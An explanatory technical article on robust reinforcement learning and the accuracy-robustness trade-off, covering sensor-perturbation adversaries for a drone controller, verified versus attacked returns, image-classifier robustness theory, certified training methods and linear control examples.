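# Robust reinforcement learning and the accuracy-robustness trade-off in learned control

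## What does it mean for a learned controller to be robust, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Robust reinforcement learning studies controllers that must keep working when conditions differ from those in training, such as when a sensor reads slightly wrong, a motor delivers too little force, or a robot is heavier than it was in simulation. Sensor error has drawn the most attention. A controller that tolerates it well often earns somewhat less reward when the sensor is perfect, and researchers call this loss the accuracy-robustness trade-off, after a similar effect in image classifiers. The apparent size of the loss depends a good deal on how researchers measure robustness.

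### The drone and its decision process

A drone that must hold its altitude with a noisy sensor makes a convenient example, because its state consists of only two numbers. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it as one of their test problems. The drone moves only up and down. Its state is its height $z$ relative to the target and its vertical speed $\dot z$. The controller picks an action $a$ between −1 and 1, which sets the thrust, and the physics follows

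$$\ddot z = \frac{a+1}{2m} - g$$

with mass $m = 0.05$ kg and gravity $g = 9.81$ m/s². At $a = -1$ the motors are off and the drone falls freely. At $a = 1$ it accelerates upward at about 10.2 m/s², and at $a = -0.019$ it hovers. Each step brings a reward of $-(|z| + 0.01|\dot z|)$, so a perfect step scores zero and everything else scores below it. A flight starts at rest, up to 4 m above or below the target, and lasts three seconds.

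States, actions, rewards and a rule for what happens next make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the probabilities of the next state, and the earlier history adds nothing. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action from the state. The quantity to maximise, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it, is the expected discounted return

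$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Wendl and colleagues use 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. None of this is foreign to control engineering. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes the whole subject as optimal control for a system whose dynamics are unknown, so that the learner has to find out what its actions do by trying them.

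The drone's controller learns with two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which maps a state to an action. The critic estimates the return that will follow a given state and action. Each training update moves the critic's estimate toward the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next step, and adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. After training, only the actor flies the drone, so robustness depends on how sensitive the actor is to its input.

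### Errors inside a box

In flight the actor receives a measurement of the state, and the measurement is a little off. Wendl and colleagues write the measurement as $\nu(s,t)$, a function of the true state $s$ and the time $t$, and allow any such function that satisfies

$$\|\nu(s,t) - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, the largest error in each component of the input. The possible measurements fill a box around the true state. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a drone hovering 1 m above its target may produce any height reading from 0.9 to 1.1 m, together with any speed reading from −0.1 to 0.1 m/s. (Using one radius for metres and metres per second alike is a convention. Whether 0.1 is a lot depends on the sensor and on the units.)

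The robust objective is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r\big(s_t, \pi(\nu(s_t,t))\big)\right]$$

The minimum finds the pattern of errors within the box that reduces a given policy's total reward the most. The maximum then picks the policy with the highest total reward under its own worst pattern. Neither step uses probabilities for the errors. Wendl and colleagues justify this on practical grounds, since engineers often know a bound on a sensor's error without knowing its distribution. The approach is somewhat pessimistic, because the policy has to prepare for a sensor that errs in the most harmful direction at every step, which few real sensors do.

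Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An imaginary adversary picks the observation from a permitted set around the true state, usually the box. The adversary changes only what the policy receives, so the drone's next state still follows from its true position and the action taken. Adding this adversary to an ordinary decision process removes the guarantee that a best policy exists.

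### One pass through the network, many steps of flight

Two sets describe what a box of possible measurements can lead to. The action set contains every action the policy can output for the measurements in the box around one state. The reachable set contains every state the drone can be in at a given time, after many rounds of measuring, acting and moving.

A hand-written policy shows how the action set and the reachable set differ. Suppose $a = -0.019 - 0.5z - 0.3\dot z$, which pushes the drone back toward the target and damps its speed. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, measurement errors can shift the action by at most $(0.5 + 0.3) \times 0.1 = 0.08$ either way, and that interval is the action set. A shift of 0.08 changes this drone's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², which would carry it 3.6 m off course if left uncorrected for three seconds. But the policy corrects the drift, because a drone that drifts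 upward soon produces higher readings. The worst constant error leaves the drone hovering 0.16 m from the target, and an error that changes sign in time with the drone's own oscillation can push it to about 0.18 m. So for an action set of fixed width, the reachable set can stay small or grow without limit, depending on the physics and on how well the policy recovers.

Computing the action set takes one line of arithmetic for this linear rule but is much harder for a neural network. The networks here use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative splits the calculation into two cases, and the number of cases grows exponentially for inputs with many components. Finding the exact action set is NP-hard, which means no known method has a running time that stays manageable as networks grow.

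Verification programs therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set that contains the true one and may be larger. If two units carry the same sensor error, somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but a program that tracks each unit's range separately gets −0.2 to 0.2. Wendl and colleagues use zonotopes, a family of shapes that keep track of such shared errors, but even these must be enlarged at every ReLU unit that might switch between zero and positive output. In a reachability calculation, the excess from one step becomes part of the input to the next, and the program enlarges the set further to cover nonlinear physics and the motion between time steps.

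An enclosure can be used to prove that a controller is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the enclosure of the drone's reachable heights stays above the ground, the drone cannot crash under any allowed error. If the enclosure touches the ground, the drone may still be safe, because the part that touches may contain only heights the drone can't reach.

### Nominal, attacked and verified return

The nominal return is what a policy earns when its measurements are exact. (Recht uses "nominal control" for something else, a design that treats an estimated model of the system as true.)

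The attacked return is the policy's return when a particular procedure chooses the errors. A crude procedure draws random noise from the box. Stronger attacks use the critic to find a reading that leads to a bad action, or search for the reading that changes the action most, as in the maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues.

The verified return is a proved lower bound on the return under every allowed error. For the drone, Wendl and colleagues compute an enclosure $\mathcal{S}_t$ of the reachable states at each step, find the state in it with the largest penalty, and charge the policy that penalty:

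$$\underline{V} = -\sum_t \gamma^t \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}_t} \left(|z| + 0.01|\dot z|\right)$$

This bound is pessimistic for two reasons. The enclosures may include states the drone can never reach, and the worst states at different steps may belong to different flights, so that no single flight passes through all of them. The proof also covers only the modelled drone, so the bound does not apply to a real drone with a different mass.

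An attack is one candidate for the worst error pattern, and the true worst pattern is at least as harmful. For the same starting state, then,

$$\text{verified return} \le \text{true worst case} \le \text{attacked return}$$

The nominal return is also an upper limit on the worst case, since zero error is always allowed. Suppose a policy has a nominal return of −10, an attacked return of −12 and a verified return of −40. Its true worst case lies between −40 and −12. The attack may have missed a much more harmful error pattern, or the policy may be fine and the enclosure loose. Finding out which requires narrowing the gap, either with stronger attacks that lower the upper limit or with tighter enclosures that raise the lower limit.

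Wendl and colleagues compared adversarial training, which feeds the network individual harmful inputs, with their own set-based training, which passes the whole box of inputs through the network and penalises the size of the output set. Adversarially trained controllers beat standard ones under the attacks they had trained on, but their verified returns were no better. Wendl and colleagues conclude that these controllers resist only those attacks. That may well be right, but they also note that enclosures can become very loose for networks whose training took no account of them, so a low verified return is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks. In their navigation task, where a vehicle must avoid an obstacle, all four verification programs verified the set-based controller, but only two verified the standard one. Because all four programs checked the same standard controller, the two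 failures reflect the programs' methods more than any weakness in the controller.

Weak attacks mislead in the opposite direction, by making a policy look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks relying on the critic from training can be weak, and designed theirs to work without it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wendl and colleagues found that the maximal action difference attack did more damage than uniform random noise of the same radius. They know of no program that can compute reachable sets for such robots, so the only available measure of robustness there is the return under attack, which is an upper bound on the worst-case return.

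### Why a percentage loss misleads

Many studies condense robustness into one figure, the relative degradation. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wibowo, Santos and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{\text{reference score} - \text{score under changed conditions}}{\text{reference score}} \times 100\%$$

*MEMBOT* (2025), a study of robots whose observations sometimes drop out, uses the same ratio with the sign reversed. It calls this ratio crucial but also reports success rates and average rewards.

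A controller can have zero degradation and still perform badly. A drone policy that outputs $a = -0.019$ whatever the sensor reads has an action set of a single point, so its nominal and attacked returns are equal under every attack and its degradation is zero. It is perfectly robust to sensor error, but a drone that starts 4 m from the target will hover there for the whole flight, incurring a penalty of 4 at every step. The linear policy above loses reward under attack, but once it has settled near the target its worst penalty is about 0.18.

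Less extreme versions appear in published benchmarks. Wibowo and colleagues compare methods for driving a simulated car from camera images, trained in one kind of weather and tested in others. In the hardest weather, a method called DrQ has the smallest relative loss, about 40 per cent, as its score falls from 38 to 23. Another method, SRM, loses about 51 per cent but still scores higher, falling from 92 to 45. Because relative loss can favour a method with a low reference score, Wibowo and colleagues keep the raw scores in their tables.

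The ratio has another defect that better controllers would not fix. Adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage even though, as Grand-Clément points out, it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A fall in return from 100 to 50 is a loss of 50 per cent, but if a constant bonus adds 900 to both returns, the same fall is a loss of 5 per cent. When returns are negative, as the drone's always are, the formula gives the wrong sign, so a drop from −10 to −20 counts as an improvement. Reporting the raw nominal, attacked and verified returns, each at a stated perturbation radius, avoids all of these problems.

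### Other things that can go wrong

Observation errors are one of several kinds of uncertainty in robust reinforcement learning. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common framework of more than sixty tasks in which disturbances can affect the observation, the action or the environment itself. It found that current methods often fall short under just one of these. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, on which a standard controller scored 5751 undisturbed, 3790 with random noise of standard deviation 0.10 on its actions, and 901 with noise of the same standard deviation on its observations. Noise of the same standard deviation may not be equally severe in both places, so these scores do not prove that controllers are generally more vulnerable to observation noise than to action noise.

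With uncertain dynamics, the policy receives the true state but the physics differs from the model. For example, the drone weighs 60 grams instead of 50. A robust decision process handles this by maximising the return under the worst transition probabilities in a plausible set, which might come from confidence intervals around past data. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated modelling errors as extra forces and trained a second network to apply them, rewarding it for reducing the controller's return. Their controllers did better than the baseline on most tasks, even with no disturbance. However, *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can learn faster than the controller and destabilise training, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites instability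 even in simple linear problems.

Errors can also occur between the policy and the motors. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study two adversaries. One takes over with a fixed probability, which resembles a sudden push, and the other blends a bounded perturbation into every action, which resembles a constant force. They show that the takeover model is a special case of a robust decision process. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead add an error of at most $\epsilon$ to each component of the action. A sensor error also reaches the drone only through the action, but the policy determines how much the error changes that action. A gust of wind pushes just as hard whatever the policy, whereas a wrong reading can only make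 the policy select another action from the action set, and training can make that set smaller.

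## Why do robust image classifiers lose accuracy?

Much of the theory about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from image classification, where researchers encountered it before they studied learned controllers. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and airplanes. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so a perturbation radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8, which people barely notice.

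The three kinds of return have close equivalents in image classification. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after a particular attack has perturbed the images. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. The true worst-case accuracy again lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

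In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network that labelled 93.81 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under an attack of radius 0.031 (about 8/255). They also tested adversarial training, which searches the box around each training image in several small steps for a perturbation that raises the network's loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed image. This raised accuracy under attack to 43.51 per cent but lowered standard accuracy to 83.51 per cent. Researchers disagree about the cause of this ten-point drop.

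### One strong feature and many weak ones

One answer is that the data force the loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no training method can avoid it. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

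The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95 per cent. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve centred a tiny distance $\eta$ from zero, on the label's side. With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87 per cent of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy will rely on that average.

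If an attacker shifts every feature by $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$, the strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. The centre of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, so the classifier that relies on it is right 0.13 per cent of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is not a peculiarity of one classifier. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has, for $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$,

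$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a standard error of 1 per cent caps robust accuracy at 19 per cent, and a standard error of 4 per cent caps it at 76 per cent.

Robust image classifiers lose accuracy because some attacked examples are indistinguishable from natural ones. After an attack, a positive example with a correct strong feature has a positive strong feature and weak features that point to the negative class. The 5 per cent of negative examples whose strong feature is wrong look the same, so a classifier that labels some share of the attacked positives correctly will mislabel the same share of those negatives. If it may err on only 1 per cent of examples, it can mislabel at most a fifth of that 5 per cent, and so can correctly label at most a fifth of the attacked positives with a correct strong feature, which is 19 per cent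 of all positives. The same limit applies with the classes swapped. A classifier that ignores the weak features gets 95 per cent for both standard and robust accuracy, which is the highest robust accuracy possible. More data would not help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built from the exact distribution.

Photographs may not resemble this construction. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy on small training sets, especially of handwritten digits, but reduced it on full training sets. That fits their account, since a network needs many examples before it can exploit weak cues, but it would also happen if robust training needed more data than these sets contain. They tested the account more directly with linear classifiers on the digits. As they let ordinary training use more pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, standard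 accuracy rose and robustness fell. Linear classifiers on digits are very different from deep networks on photographs, though, so this result may not carry over.

### Wrong answers and narrow margins

A robust classifier can fail in two ways, and it helps to count them separately. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote the robust error, the share of examples for which some allowed perturbation gives a wrong label, as a sum:

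$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, where the label changes. Yang and colleagues' ordinary network had a natural error of 6.19 per cent and a boundary error of 93.81 per cent, so every test image it classified correctly lay within $\epsilon$ of the boundary.

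The sum is true by definition and does not by itself imply a trade-off, since boundary error could fall while natural error stayed the same. In some problems, however, boundary error cannot fall unless natural error rises. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly along a line, with labels that alternate in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error but a robust error of 100 per cent, because every point has a boundary within reach. A classifier that always answers "positive" ignores its input, like the drone policy that hovers whatever its sensor reads. It is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and that is the lowest robust error possible.

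Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The sign of the score $f(X)$ is the predicted label, $Y$ is the true label, and $\phi$ is a smooth substitute for counting errors that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term favors correct predictions. The second is a robustness penalty that grows when the score of a perturbed image $X'$ disagrees with the score of the original. This penalty doesn't depend on the true label, so a network that gives both images the same wrong label incurs little penalty from it. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the striped example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very small $\lambda$ leads to the constant classifier.

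In tests by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adding a weak robustness penalty lowered standard accuracy much more than strengthening the penalty did. TRADES with a penalty weight of 1 had a standard accuracy of 84.96 per cent, about nine points below the ordinary network. Raising the weight to 6 lifted accuracy under attack from 43.66 to 48.58 per cent and lowered standard accuracy by only another half a point.

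### Are the classes too close together?

Yang and colleagues dispute that classifiers of real images must trade accuracy for robustness. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label, defined as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such distance was 0.212. Attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.031 can bring two images at most 0.062 closer together, even if both are attacked, so they could not make two of these images with different labels identical. Three other datasets gave similar results, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

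They then proved that if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier makes no errors under any perturbation smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the assigned class is still correct. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual attack.

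The proof is sound, but the measured distances can't settle whether CIFAR-10 comes from a separated distribution. The theorem requires separation between all the images that could ever occur, and Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets, a limitation they acknowledge. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values. The distribution constructed by Tsipras and colleagues would also look separated by this measure, even though it has a proven trade-off. In a sample of 50,000 examples with the numbers above, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, far more than the attack size of 0.06. Yang and colleagues point out that this distribution is not truly separated, because bell curves have infinite tails, but no sample of realistic size would reveal this.

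Overlap between classes does not always produce a trade-off either. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best possible classifiers for classes that follow overlapping bell curves. When two classes are equally common, the midpoint between them is the best boundary with or without an attacker, so there is no trade-off. A trade-off is unavoidable when one class is more common than the other. Suppose a single measurement has standard deviation 1 and centres on +1 for 90 per cent of cases and on −1 for the rest. The boundary with the lowest standard error is at −1.10. Against perturbations of up to 0.5, the best boundary is at −2.20, which misclassifies more of the rare class to protect the common one. Moving the boundary there raises standard error from 7.0 to 8.9 per cent and lowers robust error from 12.2 to 9.9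 per cent. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in every class, so class imbalance does not straightforwardly explain the loss of accuracy there.

The better evidence for Yang and colleagues' view is how robust networks perform on new images. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84 per cent of its training images but 83.51 per cent of the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. Under attack, the gap was 50 points. Longer training can also lower robust test accuracy, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as peaking early in training, just after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falling significantly.

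Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy under attack of their strongest TRADES network from 48.58 to 52.32 per cent and its standard accuracy from 84.46 to 84.69 per cent. Since both measures improved, the network had not yet reached a point where the data required trading one for the other. But the best standard accuracy of any robust network with dropout was 86.43 per cent, more than seven points below that of the ordinary network.

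Later progress supports the same conclusion. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at radius 8/255 has a standard accuracy of 93.6 per cent and an accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Both figures are far above those of 2020, so much of the early loss must have come from training methods, network size or training data rather than a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

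The best ordinary network still reaches 99.5 per cent, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. That gap reflects differences in design as well as robustness, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture where a published score existed. The average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These averages include old and weak models. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap better training could close, and the evidence above is consistent with a few points of unavoidable loss, of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe.

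### Training on bounds

Adversarial training leaves open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Certified training aims for networks that a verifier can prove robust, and the usual way is to put the verifier's bounds into the loss. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a whole box of images through the network. If the box entering a layer has centre $c$ and half-width $\delta$, and the layer has weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the box that leaves it has

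$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad \delta' = |W|\,\delta$$

A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. At the last layer, the method takes the lowest possible score for the true label and the highest possible score for every other label, and computes the loss from these scores. If the true label's score is still the highest, the network is provably robust on that image. This interval loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

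Each interval for the first layer's weighted sums is exact, because the attacker can change every pixel independently. Units in later layers depend on the same pixel changes, but the method ignores this, so its intervals there are too wide. The loss therefore penalises weights whose only harm is to widen the intervals. This leaves the network fewer ways to fit the data, which lowers its standard accuracy.

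CROWN computes tighter bounds than plain intervals by enclosing each ReLU unit between two straight lines, which preserves some of the dependence between units. For years, networks trained on such bounds did worse than networks trained on intervals, although tighter bounds should help. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, because a small change in the weights can change which line fits a unit best. The other is that training on intervals produces networks for which intervals are fairly tight, and training on other bounds does not. A bound that is very loose on an ordinary network may be quite accurate on a network trained with it.

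Poor tuning also accounted for some of the lost accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method with the same automated search over its settings. At radius 2/255, the hybrid CROWN-IBP then reached 76.33 per cent standard and 60.94 per cent certified accuracy, against 69.18 and 55.99 for plain interval bounds. At 8/255, plain interval bounds still had slightly higher certified accuracy, 35.35 per cent against 34.41, and the best CROWN-IBP settings put almost no weight on the tighter bound by the end of training. The old rule that looser bounds are better therefore seems to hold only at the larger radius.

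Most recent methods minimise a mixture of the loss under attack and the interval loss, $(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$ or something close to it. The mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a slower verifier that splits the problem into cases has to prove robustness after training. Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on a dataset of 200 classes. As they lowered it, standard accuracy rose, and certified accuracy also rose up to a point before it collapsed. Too much weight on the interval loss had therefore reduced standard accuracy more than certification required.

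### Current scores on CIFAR-10

The best recent methods train the certified network to imitate a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. In AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues), the certified network copies the teacher's label probabilities. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, in which it copies the teacher's internal features. SortNet is an older design whose structure limits how fast its outputs can change as its input changes.

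| Radius | Network | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Best ordinary network (Bunzel) | 99.5 | – | – |
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher (De Palma) | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Most robust model under attack (Bunzel) | 93.6 | 75.28 | – |
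| 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher (De Palma) | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist (De Palma) | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| 8/255 | SortNet (Melis and colleagues) | 54.84 | – | 40.39 |

The 93.6 per cent model is a far larger network than the seven-layer ones used for certification, so its lead of about 40 points over AD-CERT is not the price of a proof. De Palma's teachers and students share an architecture and make a fairer comparison. The move from adversarial to certified training cost about 7 points of standard accuracy at radius 2/255 and 23 at 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell as well, by 3 to 5 points. What the student gains is certainty. The true robust accuracy of AD-CERT at 8/255 lies between 35.84 and 36.69 per cent, whereas the teacher's could be anywhere from zero to 41.62. (De Palma ran the verifier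 on the teachers for only 500 images, with at most ten minutes for each, so their certified scores reflect the difficulty of the proof as much as any weakness.)

Small differences between certified methods mean little. Researchers commonly tune settings on the test images, and when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse. Kaulen and colleagues also treat differences of up to half a point as noise. By that standard, AD-CERT's certified score at 8/255 matches the 35.35 per cent achieved by plain interval training, a method from the late 2010s. SortNet's lead of more than four points is too large to dismiss as noise. De Palma suspects that ordinary ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius.

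## What does robustness cost in a linear system, where it can be computed?

Researchers can only estimate how much accuracy a robust image classifier must lose, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. In a linear control system, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and some noise, an engineer can calculate the best controller, how far sensor errors can push the system, and how much performance a more robust controller would lose. For a system with one state variable, the calculation takes a few lines and shows that a controller less sensitive to its sensor does not always keep the system closer to its target.

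### One state variable

Let the state $x$ be a single number with a target of zero, and let the system, which control engineers call the plant, follow

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,(x_t + e_t), \qquad |e_t| \le \epsilon$$

The action $u_t$ is $-k$ times the sensor reading, where $k$ is the controller's gain. The reading includes a sensor error $e_t$. The process noise $w_t$ is a random disturbance to the state, with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant $a$ determines how a deviation changes without control. The plant is stable at $a = 0.8$, where a deviation shrinks by a fifth at every step, and unstable at $a = 1.2$, where it grows by a fifth.

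The action set is an interval of half-width $k\epsilon$, so a lower gain always narrows it. To find the reachable set, leave out the process noise, so that only sensor errors move the state. If the state is within $r$ of zero, the next state $(a-k)x_t - k e_t$ is within $|a-k|\,r + k\epsilon$. Starting from zero, this distance grows until it no longer changes from one step to the next, at

$$r = \frac{k\,\epsilon}{1 - |a-k|}$$

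provided that $|a-k|$ is below 1.

The nominal cost is the average of $x^2 + u^2$ per step when the measurements are exact (the nominal return with its sign reversed, so lower is better). The variance $v$ of the state settles where $v = (a-k)^2 v + 1$, which gives

$$\text{nominal cost} = \frac{1 + k^2}{1 - (a-k)^2}$$

| Plant | Gain $k$ | Half-width of action set | Reachable radius | Nominal cost |
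|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, $a = 0.8$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.78 |
| | 0.2 | 0.20 $\epsilon$ | 0.50 $\epsilon$ | 1.63 |
| | 0.46 (lowest cost) | 0.46 $\epsilon$ | 0.70 $\epsilon$ | 1.37 |
| Unstable, $a = 1.2$ | 0.5 | 0.50 $\epsilon$ | 1.67 $\epsilon$ | 2.45 |
| | 0.79 (lowest cost) | 0.79 $\epsilon$ | 1.34 $\epsilon$ | 1.95 |
| | 1.2 | 1.20 $\epsilon$ | 1.20 $\epsilon$ | 2.44 |

The stable plant shows the expected accuracy-robustness trade-off. Lowering the gain from 0.46 to 0.2 shrinks the reachable radius by 28 per cent and raises the nominal cost by 19 per cent. A gain of zero makes the controller immune to sensor errors, like the drone policy that always hovers, but it doubles the cost.

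In the unstable plant, lowering the gain from 0.79 to 0.5 also narrows the action set, but it increases both the reachable radius and the cost. The controller responds less to sensor errors, but also to real deviations, which grow on their own. Shrinking the reachable set requires a higher gain. At 1.2, the controller cancels the whole measured deviation in one step, leaving only 1.2 times the latest sensor error. No other gain gives a smaller radius in this plant, but the cost is 25 per cent above the optimum.

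A less sensitive policy does not always give a smaller reachable set. For gains below $a$, the set's radius is $k\epsilon/(k + 1 - a)$. When $a$ is below 1, the radius rises with the gain. When $a$ is above 1, the radius falls as the gain rises, and it becomes infinite if the gain drops to $a - 1$. This also matters for neural policies, because set-based training penalises the size of the action set.

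Even in the stable plant, the advantage of a low gain depends on other disturbances being small. If another disturbance can push the state by up to $D$ at each step, the radius of the reachable set becomes $(k\epsilon + D)/(1 - |a-k|)$. With $a = 0.8$ and $D = 0.2\epsilon$, the radius is $\epsilon$ for every gain up to 0.8. If $D$ is any larger, lowering the gain in this range makes the reachable set bigger.

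Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, trained policies to make a simulated vehicle follow a path by imitating the optimal controller. They capped each policy's sensitivity, which is how much the action can change per unit change in the measurement. The optimal controller's sensitivity was 0.51, so a policy with a cap of 1 copied it exactly. A policy with a cap of 0.1 followed the path less well when measurements were exact, but measurement errors of up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance. Al Makdah and colleagues suggest that nominal performance can improve only at the expense of robustness. That can't be a general rule, because raising the gain of the unstable plant from 0.5 to 0.79 improves both.

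### Random noise and worst-case disturbances

The gains of 0.46 and 0.79 minimise the expected cost under random noise. Control engineers call this average-case problem $H_2$ control. Its best-known form is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), where the cost is quadratic, like the one above, and the controller measures the state exactly. $H_\infty$ ("H-infinity") control instead minimises the harm from the worst disturbance whose total energy, the sum of its squares over time, stays within a limit. *Mixed* control is a compromise between the two. *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (2024) describes it as finding the best average-case controller among those with a given worst-case guarantee. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) likewise uses the $H_2$ part for nominal performance and the $H_\infty$ part for robustness.

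Unlike a perturbation radius, an energy limit lets an adversary save up for one large disturbance.

Engineers have long known that worst-case controllers tend to do poorly under ordinary noise, but not by how much. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, worked out bounds on the loss by borrowing the idea of adversarial training from machine learning. In the version where the controller measures the whole state exactly, the plant is

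$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t + d_t$$

where $x$ and $u$ may now have several components, $w_t$ is random noise and an adversary picks $d_t$. The cost per step is $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, with matrices $Q$ and $R$ that weight deviations and effort. The nominal cost is the average with noise only. The robust cost is the worst average with the adversary only, and the adversarial cost includes both. The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far, including the current noise, but can't see the future.

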